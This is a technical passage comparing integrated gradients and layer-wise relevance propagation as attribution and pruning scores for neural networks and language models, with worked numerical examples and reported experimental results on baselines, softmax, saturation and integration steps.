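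Suppose that only one activation hⱼ moves, from zero to its actual value, while the others stay where they are. Completeness then applies to a function of one variable:

IG(hⱼ) = F(h) − F(h with hⱼ = 0)

This score exactly equals the effect of zeroing that unit on that input. The same holds for a single weight or a neuron's whole row of weights. But each unit needs its own path, so zeroing the units one at a time takes less compute.

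Moving all units together gives every score from one path. These scores divide up the effect of zeroing everything at once, and they can be far from the effect of zeroing any one unit. Three small functions show how far:

| Function | Values of a and b | IG scores, moving both | Drop from zeroing a alone, b alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a · b | 3 and 4 | 6 and 6 | 12 and 12 |
| min(a + b, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
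| min(a, b) | 1 and 3 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

In the product, each factor is necessary, and IG splits the credit as LRP's half rule does. In the second row, either unit could replace the other, yet both get credit. The last row is the most awkward for pruning because b scores zero even though deleting it would destroy the output.

Shrikumar and colleagues measured this kind of gap on a network that reads handwritten digits. For each image, they reset the 10% of a layer's neurons that had moved furthest from their baseline activations, then compared the actual change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the average error was 457.9 for conductance with ten steps and 457.3 for a single gradient times the change in activation. In the second layer, the errors were 255.5 and 255.3. Integration did not reduce the error in this test, but the researchers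 warn against generalising because single gradients fail under saturation.

For each of 100 images, Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring filters in an image classifier and removed them one at a time. The drop in the predicted label's score correlated at 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with activation times gradient. They consider this test biased towards activation times gradient because removing one filter resembles a single gradient step. Their objection is fair if the goal is explanation, but someone who wants to delete one filter needs to predict exactly this drop. In another test, they removed filters in order of conductance until the predicted label changed, which took 3.7 filters on average.

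When the network is small, each neuron can have its own path. *SInGE* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) shrinks a neuron's weights towards zero by a constant factor per step and adds up the size of the weights times the size of the gradient at each step. It does this because a gradient can be small at the trained weights and rise steeply as they shrink. The method ignores signs, so completeness does not hold and the score does not equal the effect of deleting the neuron, but it still ranked neurons well. The researchers pruned a ResNet-56 image classifier with 93.5% accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, without retraining it. With 85% of the parameters removed, accuracy was 19% when they were selected by magnitude, 28% by gradient, 90.3% by magnitude times gradient, and 92.8% by the integrated version, so most of the gain came from multiplying magnitude by gradient. Integration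 made a large difference only under heavier pruning. With 90% removed, the integrated version kept 85.4% accuracy, while the other three fell to 10%, the level of guessing.

### When IG and LRP agree

The two-neuron network from the previous section computes

y = 2 · ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

and returns 5 for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. LRP scored its four first-layer weights 6, −4, 1 and 2. Now scale all six weights by α, in both layers. Each hidden activation becomes α times its normal value, and the second layer multiplies it by α again, so the output is 5α². No ReLU switches on or off along the way.

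For a first-layer weight w, which connects an input x to a hidden neuron with outgoing weight v, the gradient at position α is x · αv. Its IG score is

w · ∫₀¹ x · αv dα = wxv · ∫₀¹ α dα = ½ · wxv

The product wxv is the weight's LRP score, so IG gives the first-layer weights exactly half their LRP scores, or 3, −2, 0.5 and 1. The second-layer weights also get half, 1 and 1.5 instead of 2 and 3. IG and LRP therefore rank the weights in the same order. The IG scores are half as large because LRP assigns the full output of 5 to each layer's weights, whereas IG divides the 5 between the two layers, giving 2.5 to each.

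In a plain chain of L layers without biases, the factor is 1/L. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves more generally that, with a zero baseline, if scaling all the variables by α multiplies the output by αᵏ, IG equals the variable times its gradient, divided by k. For inputs and activations in such a network, k is 1, so IG is the variable times its gradient. Conductance and a path over the activations both give the hidden neurons scores of 2 and 3, the same as LRP.

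### What breaks the agreement

Biases stay fixed while the rest of the network scales, so neurons can switch on partway along the path. For example, ReLU(h − 1) outputs 0.1 at h = 1.1. Basic LRP assigns 1.1 to h and −1 to the bias. IG from zero assigns only 0.1 to h, because it counts only the part of the path where the neuron is active. Two neurons with similar LRP relevance can therefore have very different IG scores if one has only just crossed its threshold.

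**Residual connections** break the agreement between IG and LRP for weight paths, even without biases. A signal that passes through five layers is multiplied by α⁵, while one that skips three of them is multiplied by α². The weights' IG scores then no longer differ from their LRP scores by a common factor, and weights on short routes rise in the IG ranking.

LRP and IG treat saturation and curvature in smooth activation functions differently. LRP's identity rule uses the ratio of output to input, which for a function that passes through zero is its average slope between zero and the actual input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes this for ReLU and tanh. LRP therefore averages each function's slope separately and multiplies the averages, while IG multiplies the slopes at each point of the path and then averages the products.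 For x₁² · x₂ with both inputs at 1, LRP with the identity and half rules gives 1/2 to each input, while IG gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂.

Normalisation causes a larger discrepancy. Suppose RMSNorm acts on the vector (1, 1), with the small constant in its divisor set to 0.00001, and the target is the first output coordinate, which is about 1. LRP with the divisor treated as a constant gives the two inputs 1 and 0. IG from a zero baseline gives them about 3.7 and −2.7, because raising the second input also raises the divisor and lowers the target. The output reaches 95% of its final value in the first hundredth of the path, so a coarse sum would miss most of the change.

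**Softmax** gives uniform attention at the start of the path, where all match scores are zero. In the previous section's attention example, the match scores were 1.1 and 0, the values 4 and 8, and the output 5. If scores and values grow together from zero, the first attention weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and averages about 0.63. IG attributes about 2.5 and 3.0 to the values, and about −0.5 to the first match score. CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights at 0.75 and 0.25, attributes 3 and 2 to the values, so it ranks them in the opposite order from IG.

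**LRP's ε and γ rules** also move its scores away from the gradient. With γ = 1, the four first-layer weights in the two-neuron network get scores of 3, −1, 1 and 2. By absolute size, the fourth weight ranks above the second, while IG and basic LRP rank the second well above the fourth.

### Steps and cost

Computers approximate the integral by a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ,  for k = 1, …, m

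Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. If the scores do not add up to the change in output, as completeness requires, more steps are needed.

Each step of integrated gradients (IG) takes a forward and a backward pass. For a calibration set of 128 texts, IG with 20 to 300 steps therefore needs 2,560 to 38,400 pairs of passes, compared with 128 for LRP. In Shrikumar and colleagues' tests, conductance took 564 seconds with ten steps. DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares activations with those at a baseline in a single sweep, took about 15 seconds, although better batching would have narrowed the gap.

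A weight path has the advantage of being the same for every text, unlike an input path. For each α, one can set the weights to αW once and run the whole calibration set.

### IGU-LoRA

Cui and colleagues use IG to decide how many trainable parameters each part of a language model should get. Their method, IGU-LoRA, builds on LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that freezes a trained weight matrix W₀ and learns an update ΔW, the product of two thin matrices. The rank of the update, the width of those matrices, determines how many parameters it has. LoRA gives every layer the same rank, whereas IGU-LoRA starts with a high rank for every update, scores each update's components, and drops the lowest-scoring ones during training.

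The score of a weight w in the update is

s(w) = |w · ∫₀¹ ∂ℒ(αΔW)/∂w dα|

where ℒ is the loss. The path scales only the update, so at α = 0 the model is the original pretrained one, not an empty network. The score therefore measures how much a weight contributes to the change in loss since fine-tuning began. It does not show which pretrained weights the model needs, and the absolute value removes the difference between weights that lower the loss and weights that raise it.

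Computing the full sum at every update would be too slow, so for each small batch of training data, the method draws one random point from the interior of the path and combines the gradient there with the gradients at the two ends. It averages the resulting scores over M batches, smooths them over time, and divides them by a measure of their fluctuation, which favours weights with steady scores. A component's final score is its strength, given by its singular value, plus the average scores of the weights that make it up.

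Cui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the averaged score before smoothing is at most

|w| · C₂/(12N²) + c · |w| · B · √(log(1/δ)/M)

N is the number of intervals on the path, B and C₂ bound the size of the gradient and its second derivative along the path, and c is a constant. The first term comes from replacing the integral with a sum, and the second from sampling. With the paper's settings of N = 20 and M = 16, 1/(12N²) is 1/4,800 and 1/√M is 1/4, so random sampling is likely to be the main source of error.

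However, the proof does not quite cover the published scoring formula. The proof multiplies the sampled interior gradient by N − 1, but the formula omits this factor, so with N = 20 the two endpoints supply half the total weight in the formula instead of a twentieth. The formula also takes absolute values before averaging over batches, while the proof takes them afterwards, so gradients of opposite sign cancel only in the proof.

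IGU-LoRA outperformed both LoRA and AdaLoRA, which scores weights by a single gradient, in fine-tuning tests. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, RoBERTa-large averaged 89.4 with IGU-LoRA, 88.7 with AdaLoRA and 88.1 with LoRA. On five reasoning and question-answering tasks, Qwen-2.5-0.5B averaged 59.2 with IGU-LoRA, 57.7 with AdaLoRA and 56.6 with LoRA. All three methods trained roughly the same number of parameters in these tests. IGU-LoRA also beat LoRA on Llama-2-7B, but that result is harder to interpret because IGU-LoRA trained 40 million parameters and LoRA trained 20 million.

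Integration accounts for about a third of the method's improvement over AdaLoRA. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ and the school mathematics of GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-0.5B averaged 58.3 with the full method, 57.8 without integration, and 56.8 with AdaLoRA. Cui and colleagues also removed individual updates from the fine-tuned model. Removing an update that the method had given a high rank lowered the BoolQ score by 1.3 points, while removing a low-rank one lowered it by at most 0.1. The high-rank updates had rank 10 and the low-rank ones rank 5, so removing a high-rank update also took out more of what the model had learned in fine-tuning.

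## Where does LRP go wrong?

LRP scores depend on the order in which a network performs its calculations, even when the order makes no difference to the output. You et al. show this with the product 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the half rule assigns 12 to the 4 and 12 to the intermediate result, which is then split into 6 each for the 2 and the 3. If the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12, and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each.

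| | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, computing (2 · 3) · 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LRP, computing 2 · (3 · 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| IG from a zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drop in output if the factor becomes zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Each factor's gradient is the product of the other two, which grows as α² along the path and so averages a third of its final value. IG multiplies this average by the factor itself, so all three factors get the same score, a third of their product. These scores are too small to predict the effect of removing a factor, but they correctly rank the three as tied.

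Earlier counterexamples to implementation invariance involved ReLUs and normalisation layers. Products matter more for language models, because attention multiplies queries, keys and values. Models that leave out the softmax ("linear attention") can compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV), which are equal. The half rule gives the values half the relevance and the queries a quarter in the first case, and the reverse in the second.

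You et al. built linear attention networks of both kinds with the same weights and used them to classify MNIST handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, with 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's pixel scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, while IG's were identical. They also computed leave-one-out scores by zeroing one pixel at a time and recording the change in the logit. AttnLRP's correlation with these scores was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. IG's was −0.37, so a method can satisfy implementation invariance and still rank pixels badly.

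In an ordinary transformer, the softmax sits between the two multiplications and fixes the grouping, so regrouping can't produce two rankings of the same Llama model. But how much relevance queries, keys and values each receive is still partly a convention. Many image classifiers do have equivalent versions because they contain batch normalisation, which in a finished network only multiplies and shifts each channel by fixed numbers. Engineers can merge it into the preceding layer, which leaves the output unchanged but alters the LRP scores. Researchers therefore often merge the layers before applying LRP, a step called canonisation. You et al. suggest treating whole attention blocks in a similar way, but they leave the method to future work.

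### Errors at the softmax

The same researchers compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights constant, on two BERT models that classify the sentiment of film reviews. One reads single sentences (the SST dataset) and the other full reviews (IMDB). For leave-one-out, they masked one token at a time. They also deleted tokens cumulatively, in LeRF and MoRF order, and took the difference between the two results. A larger difference means the ranking separates important tokens from unimportant ones more clearly.

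| | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out on SST, but the two are level on IMDB. You et al. acknowledge that AttnLRP has done better than CP-LRP on insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove many tokens in order of relevance. In their own deletion tests, AttnLRP has the larger gap on SST and CP-LRP has the larger gap on IMDB. The bottom row gives a reason to be wary of leave-one-out as a benchmark. On IMDB, where they deleted tokens in chunks of 16, leave-one-out separated the tokens only about half as well as either LRP method. The effect of removing one token is a poor guide to the effect of removing many together,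 and pruning removes thousands of neuron rows together.

To find where the softmax causes errors, the researchers switched AttnLRP to CP-LRP's treatment of it in some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, switching the first five layers raised the correlation only from 0.22 to 0.26, while switching the last six raised it to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for all twelve. They conclude that the middle and late layers contribute most of the error. The IMDB results support this less well. Switching the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, came from switching the first seven, eight or nine.

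You et al. propose two explanations. The first concerns default attention, the even spread that softmax produces when all match scores are zero. LRP treats this attention as though the inputs had produced it. For example, a head with values 4 and 8 and match scores of 0 and 0 outputs 6. AttnLRP assigns 3 of the 6 to the attention weights, and this relevance is then lost because a match score of zero receives none. The values receive 1 and 2, although zeroing them would lower the output by 2 and 4.

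The second error comes from linearisation. The tangent that AttnLRP uses describes the effect of small changes in a match score, but not the effect of removing it. In the table, the values stay at 4 and 8, the output's relevance equals the output, and the match scores vary.

| Match scores | Attention weights | AttnLRP relevance of the first match score | Output minus output with that score at zero |
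|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.25 | −0.41 | −1 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −2.5 | −2 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −25 | −2 |
| 10 and 0 | nearly 1 and 0 | −0.001 | −2 |

When the attention scores are large and similar, the relevance grows in proportion to them, while the true effect stops growing at 2. When one score dominates, the softmax has almost no slope, so the relevance is close to zero. The query and key rows of a head that always attends strongly to one token could therefore get very low relevance even if the model depends on that attention.

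### Saturation

The flat softmax is one case of a wider blind spot. In the previous section's example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the basic rule gives x no relevance at x = 2. To see what this means for parameters, write the function as

f(x) = 1 + v · ReLU(1 + wx),  with w = −1 and v = −1

At x = 2 the ReLU outputs zero, so LRP gives both weights a score of zero. This is correct for v, because deleting v doesn't change the output. It is also correct for the neuron's whole row, including the bias, because deleting the row doesn't change the output either. But it is wrong for w, because deleting only w leaves ReLU(1) = 1, and the output falls from 1 to 0.

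The ε and γ rules can't fix this, because they change how a neuron divides its relevance, and a neuron with zero output has none to divide. DeepLIFT can fix it because it uses a baseline. A varied calibration set also helps. At x = 0.5, the neuron is active and w scores 0.5, which is exactly the drop that deleting it would cause. The weight scores zero across the whole set only if every calibration input lies above the threshold.

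### Cancellation

As the LRP section showed, the basic rule gives very large scores when a neuron's incoming contributions nearly cancel, but some of these scores are accurate. Suppose a ReLU neuron has relevance 2 and incoming contributions of 1,001 and −1,000. The two weights get scores of 2,002 and −2,000. The negative score is accurate, since deleting that weight would raise the neuron from 1 to 1,001 and its effect on the output from 2 to 2,002. The positive score is about a thousand times too high, because deleting that weight would only lower the neuron from 1 to 0 and its effect from 2 to 0.

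Smaller versions of this problem occur all the time, and the rules that stabilise the scores introduce errors of their own. The two-neuron network from the LRP section, with inputs 1 and 2 and output 5, is small enough to check every deletion:

| Weight | Change in output if deleted | Basic rule | γ-rule, γ = 1 | z⁺-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to h₁ (3) | −2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| x₂ to h₁ (−1) | +4 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
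| x₁ to h₂ (1) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ to h₂ (1) | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The γ-rule and the z⁺-rule bring the inflated score of 6 closer to the actual drop of 2 by discounting negative contributions. But the most important weight in this network is negative, so pruning by the z⁺-rule would remove it first and raise the output from 5 to 9.

The ε-rule shrinks all the scores in a neuron's row by the same factor, so it preserves their order within the row but lowers them relative to other rows. A large ε therefore suppresses exploding scores by marking neurons whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel as unimportant.

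Another family, the αβ-rule, distributes relevance separately over positive and negative contributions. In the general form given by *Playing the network backward*, the positive contributions share α times the neuron's relevance and the negative ones share −β times it, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺-rule. The common choice α = 2, β = 1 keeps negative scores but can inflate the scores of trivial contributions. For example, if a neuron with relevance 10 has positive contributions totaling 5 and a single negative contribution of −0.01, the negative one receives −10, compared with about −0.02 under the basic rule.

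### Positive-only rules and the choice of target

Rules that ignore negative contributions, such as the z⁺-rule, produce clean heatmaps, which is partly why they are popular, but these heatmaps can have little to do with the output they are supposed to explain. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applied the z⁺-rule to three image classifiers and found almost identical maps for different target classes, even randomly chosen ones. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) describes the z⁺-rule as the least noisy, but it chose the γ-rule for one object detector's example heatmaps because that rule was stable and more faithful.

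Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced the problem to repeated averaging. Under the z⁺-rule, each layer passes relevance down in fractions between 0 and 1. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 0.6 of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 0.4 to the other. Relevance of (1, 0) at the top becomes (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496). Starting from (0, 1) gives the same numbers in reverse order, so after three layers the results for the two targets are nearly the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then change only the size of the result. The proof does not apply when fractions are negative, and in their tests the relevance did not converge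 under the basic rule.

They tested this on a small six-layer network, VGG-16, and ResNet-50, with 200 validation images. In one test they replaced the relevance at the final layer with two random vectors, ran each back through the network, and compared the directions of the results. For every modified rule except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 in some of the networks. The directions also converged under the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1, so keeping some negative relevance isn't always enough to prevent this. For the z⁺-rule, the similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

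*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) shows another weakness of the z⁺-rule. It takes a version of VGG19 in which each classification head sees only one cell of a grid of images, then adds two neurons to a layer without changing the network's function. Under the z⁺-rule, nearly all the relevance flows through the new positive neuron to images that the head can't see.

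A common remedy is a composite, which uses different rules in different layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes one that researchers have recommended as "best practice", which uses the basic rule in the final dense layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. When Sixt and colleagues tested this composite on VGG-16, the heatmaps responded to changes in the last layers, but mainly by becoming brighter or darker in places, because convergence began as soon as the αβ-rule was applied. On ResNet-50, the composite did not solve the problem.

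Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include several of LRP's creators, dispute a related test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The test randomises a network's top layers, and a method passes if its heatmap changes. They point out that a method can pass by being noisy, since two noisy maps never look alike. They also argue that a faithful map should partly survive the randomisation, because the upper layers can't make the surface of a lake relevant if the lower layers don't respond to it. They illustrate this on VGG-16 with their own composite, which uses the basic rule in the dense layers and the γ-rule in the convolutional ones, with γ falling from 1 to 0.01. When they hid parts of images, several versions of LRP predicted the effect on the output better than gradients or IG did.

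These are good reasons not to rank methods by the randomisation test. The convergence result doesn't depend on that test, since Sixt and colleagues derived it from the rule itself and measured it with the trained weights. Convergence also builds up over several layers, so scores near the output can still depend on the target. *Playing the network backward* compared the whole flow of relevance through a network instead of the final heatmap, which distinguished trained from randomised networks even where their heatmaps stayed similar.

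### Tuning the rules for pruning

If the choice of rule can change a ranking this much, one option is to choose the rule by its results, as Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues did for image models in 2024. They scored each candidate rule by deleting from 0% to 95% of a network's parts in 20 steps and averaging the accuracy over the steps. The task was to tell three ImageNet classes apart, with ten calibration images per class. A Bayesian search narrowed the options, and a grid search compared those that remained.

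Using the ε-rule in every layer worked best for three of the four convolutional networks, and the best setup for the fourth differed only in its final layers. All four of the best setups ranked parts by the absolute value of their average relevance and deleted those closest to zero first. The z⁺-rule scored lower on all four networks. On ResNet-18, for example, it scored 0.57, compared with 0.69 for the best combination.

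For a vision transformer, the results depended more on the rules:

| Rules | Average accuracy, pruning neurons in linear layers | Average accuracy, pruning attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination found | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| ε-rule throughout | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Combination designed for faithful heatmaps | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| z⁺-rule | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Random order | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The z⁺-rule did slightly worse than chance on attention heads. The best combination for linear layers used the ε-rule in the early layers, the αβ-rule in the middle, the γ-rule in the late and final ones, and CP-LRP's treatment of the softmax. Some of its 0.04 advantage over the plain ε-rule may be luck, since the search selected it from many candidates by validation accuracy, but luck is less likely to explain the larger gaps.

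The combination of LRP rules designed for heatmaps gave sharper and more faithful heatmaps than the combination that pruned best. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues suggest that the ε-rule's noise is weaker in the middle of a network than at the input, and that summing relevance over a whole channel averages much of it away, which doesn't happen for a single pixel. A clean heatmap is therefore poor evidence that the same rules will pick out the right parameters.

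### From a heatmap to a ranking

A heatmap compares the inputs of one example, but a ranking of parameters may compare scores within a row, between matrices, or across many texts, and each of these comparisons is prone to different errors.

Within a row, some errors cancel. Under the basic rule, the score of a weight at one token is

wᵢⱼ · aᵢ · (Rⱼ/zⱼ)

and the last factor is the same for every weight in the row. A mistake in Rⱼ, whether it comes from the softmax or from the grouping of a product, can't change their order by absolute score at that token. After averaging, it can only give some tokens too much influence and others too little. In a heatmap, by contrast, each input collects relevance from many neurons, so the same mistake can change which input ranks highest.

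LRP can misrank rows from different matrices because its rules divide relevance differently in each. The half rule gives a gate row and its matching up row half of the product's relevance each, although zeroing either row removes the whole product. A down-projection row keeps all the relevance of its output. If a gate row scores 5 and a down row scores 6, deleting the gate row may have an effect of about 10 and deleting the down row about 6, yet a global ranking would delete the gate row first because its score is lower. AttnLRP also halves the relevance of value rows once and of query and key rows twice. Ranking each matrix separately removes these fixed factors, but not the errors from a flat or steep softmax, which differ from head to head.

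Averaging scores over texts reduces random noise, but a rare explosion can still dominate the average. In a calibration set of 128 texts, a weight that scores 600 on one text and 0 on the others averages 4.7, so it would outrank a weight that scores 4 on every text. Saturation has the opposite effect, since a weight that matters only on unusual inputs can score zero throughout the calibration set.

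Positive-only rules mislead most when the aim is to find the parameters behind a particular behaviour. A heatmap that outlines the dog for every target class still shows where the dog is. But if the relevance in the lower layers hardly depends on the target, ranking parameters there for "corgi" and for "cat" gives nearly the same list. That list will favour parts of the network that respond strongly to the image and rank last the weights that only suppress other neurons, even if the output depends heavily on them.

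## Where do integrated gradients go wrong?

IG uses the network's own gradients throughout, so it needs no special rules for softmax or products. Most of its errors come from the user's choices of where the path starts, which route it takes, and how many points on it to evaluate.

### Parts that sit at their baseline

IG multiplies a part's distance from its baseline value by an average slope. A part already at its baseline value therefore scores zero, whatever it does in the network.

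Suppose a language model has just read "The parents", and the target is the logit for "are". Neuron A responds to any noun, B to singular nouns and C to plural nouns, and the logit is

F = A − B + C

The activations are 5, 0 and 3 on this text, and would be 5, 4 and 0 on "The parent". IG can start from zero, from the average over the two texts, or from the values on the contrasting text (a counterfactual baseline).

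| Baseline | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 4 | 3 |

B ranks last with the zero baseline and first with the other two. These scores are all correct. B is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing, while setting it to 4 lowers the logit by 4. The baseline has to match the intervention that the scores are meant to predict.

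*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for an activation, even though it is the obvious baseline for someone who plans to zero neuron rows. If a neuron always stays close to 5, setting it to 0 may disrupt later layers that have never received such a value. A mean baseline avoids this, and gives a low score to a neuron whose output hardly varies. Another option, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant that gives the lowest loss. Counterfactual baselines suit narrow questions, such as which neurons track whether a noun is plural. They are risky for pruning because they give A a score of zero, although the model needs A to predict any verb.

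*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured how much a mismatched baseline matters in flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model has only 604 types of connection, few enough to intervene on each one and record the effect. IG's scores agreed substantially better with the measured effects when the baseline matched the intervention.

The improvement was larger for a single-gradient method, which Dhawan tested by replacing each connection's signal with its mean. The method's rank correlation with the true effects was 0.87 with a matching baseline and 0.13 with a zero baseline. The gap was much smaller on AUROC, which measures how well a score separates important connections from the rest: 0.97 with the matching baseline and 0.93 with the zero baseline. The zero baseline was therefore still good enough to identify most of the important connections, and its errors were probably mainly in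 the order of the weaker ones. Dhawan also found that the mean must come from other inputs, because an average over the test film still carries information about that film.

For weights, zero is a natural baseline. A weight that is already zero gets a score of zero, which is correct because deleting it changes nothing. The equivalent of a counterfactual baseline is another model's weights, such as the weights before fine-tuning, where IGU-LoRA's path starts. A mean baseline makes more sense for a whole neuron row than for a single weight. If the row's weights are set to zero and its bias to the row's average output, the neuron returns that average for every input.

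### Points that never occur

The points between the baseline and the actual value are usually not inputs that the network would ever receive, but their gradients count as much as any others. Take a network with two inputs that are always either 0 or 1:

F = x₁ + x₂ + 12x₁(1 − x₁)x₂

The last term is zero for every real input, so in practice the network just adds x₁ and x₂. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the output is 2, and removing either input lowers it by 1. IG from (0, 0) passes through points such as (0.5, 0.5), where the last term is not zero. Its scores are

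x₁: ∫₀¹ (1 + 12(1 − 2α)α) dα = −1
x₂: ∫₀¹ (1 + 12α(1 − α)) dα = 3

The attributions add up to 2, as completeness requires, but they rank two equally important inputs far apart and give one of them the wrong sign.

In language models, the point halfway along the path from a baseline vector to the vector for "good" is not a word. Similarly, a path over the weights passes through networks that nobody trained. If all weights are halved and normalisation keeps the inputs to the queries and keys at their usual size, the queries and keys are halved too, so their products fall to a quarter. Match scores of 8 and 0 for two tokens then become 2 and 0, and the attention on the first token drops from 99.97% to 88%.

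A straight path over the activations has the same problem. With a path over the inputs, the network at least computes its own activations, though still not from real text. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, defines both versions of IG for the connections between a model's parts.

### Two repairs for text

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a path that stays close to real words. The method, DIG, selects one of a word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, adjusts that neighbour's vector so that every coordinate moves steadily towards the baseline, and repeats the search from the neighbour. The adjusted points are closer to words than points on the straight line are, though they are not exactly words. For the DistilBERT model on single-sentence film reviews (SST2), the average distance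 to the nearest word fell from 0.34 to 0.23.

Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on three language models and three sets of film reviews, and reported that it outperformed IG in eight of the nine combinations. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the top-scoring 20% of words. On BERT and SST2, the DIG variant that stayed closer to real words (a distance of 0.17 rather than 0.25) had a lower, and therefore worse, comprehensiveness (0.27 rather than 0.29).

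Enguehard (2023) argued in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that the main problem was moving all the words at once, because a half-blended sentence can mean something different from the original. Sequential IG (SIG) moves one word at a time and keeps the rest of the sentence intact. Enguehard also changed the baseline from the padding token, which the model never learns to interpret, to the mask token, which replaces missing words when BERT-style models are trained. The table gives comprehensiveness for DistilBERT, with the padding results from Sanyal and Ren and the mask results from Enguehard.

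| Method and baseline | SST2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, padding | 0.248 | 0.182 | 0.208 |
| DIG, padding | 0.310 | 0.319 | 0.257 |
| IG, mask | 0.445 | 0.534 | 0.341 |
| DIG, mask | 0.384 | 0.304 | 0.273 |
| SIG, mask | 0.473 | 0.564 | 0.331 |

Gradient times input, which uses no baseline, scored almost the same in both papers, so their figures for this model are roughly comparable. Changing the baseline improved plain IG far more than changing the path did. With the mask baseline, IG had higher comprehensiveness than DIG in all nine combinations of model and dataset. SIG improved on IG in seven of the nine.

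With enough steps, SIG ranks words exactly as masking them one at a time would, but it takes far more computation. SIG moves each word alone, so completeness ties the word's total score to the effect of masking it. Masking takes one forward pass per word, while SIG takes a forward and a backward pass for each of 50 steps per word. Enguehard reports about five days of computation for 2,000 IMDB reviews on BERT or RoBERTa.

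The same shortcut applies inside a network. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) moves one component at a time from its mean to its actual value and recommends IG as the default way to predict the effect of replacing a component. If IG's prediction closely matches the effect of inserting the mean, this again confirms only that the integral is accurate.

Researchers have kept looking for better paths. Guided IG (2021) adapts the path to reduce noise, and *IG2* (2024) builds one with an iterative gradient procedure. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, lists two more: UDIG (2024), which also stays close to real words and did better than plain IG on sentiment and question answering, and EAP-GP, which avoids flat regions when searching for circuits. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) still uses a straight line, running IG for attention heads from zero in five steps.

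### Too few steps

Five steps can easily miss a sharp change. Take

f(x) = ReLU(100(x − 0.99))

on the path from 0 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the correct score is 1, but all of the rise happens in the last hundredth of the path. With 16 steps, each gradient counts for 1/16 of the path. If the points are the midpoints of the 16 intervals, the last one is at about 0.97, every gradient is zero, and the score is 0. If they are the right endpoints, the last one is at x = 1, where the slope is 100, and the score is 100/16 = 6.25.

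Using more steps does not steadily reduce the error. With 51 midpoints, the result is 1.96, because the last point now falls just past the threshold and counts for a whole interval. With 100 midpoints, the result is exactly 1.

The completeness gap detects this kind of error:

gap = (sum of the scores) − (F(x) − F(x′))

It is −1 for the 16 midpoints and 5.25 for the endpoints, and computing it takes only two forward passes beyond the IG calculation. Theoretical error bounds are less dependable here. Cui and colleagues proved a bound for IGU-LoRA that assumes the gradient varies smoothly along the path. ReLU breaks that assumption, and the trapezoidal rule that the bound is based on gives 3.125 in this example.

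A small gap does not guarantee that the individual scores are right, because errors of opposite sign cancel. Consider

F(a, b) = ReLU(100(a − 0.99)) − ReLU(100(b − 0.99))

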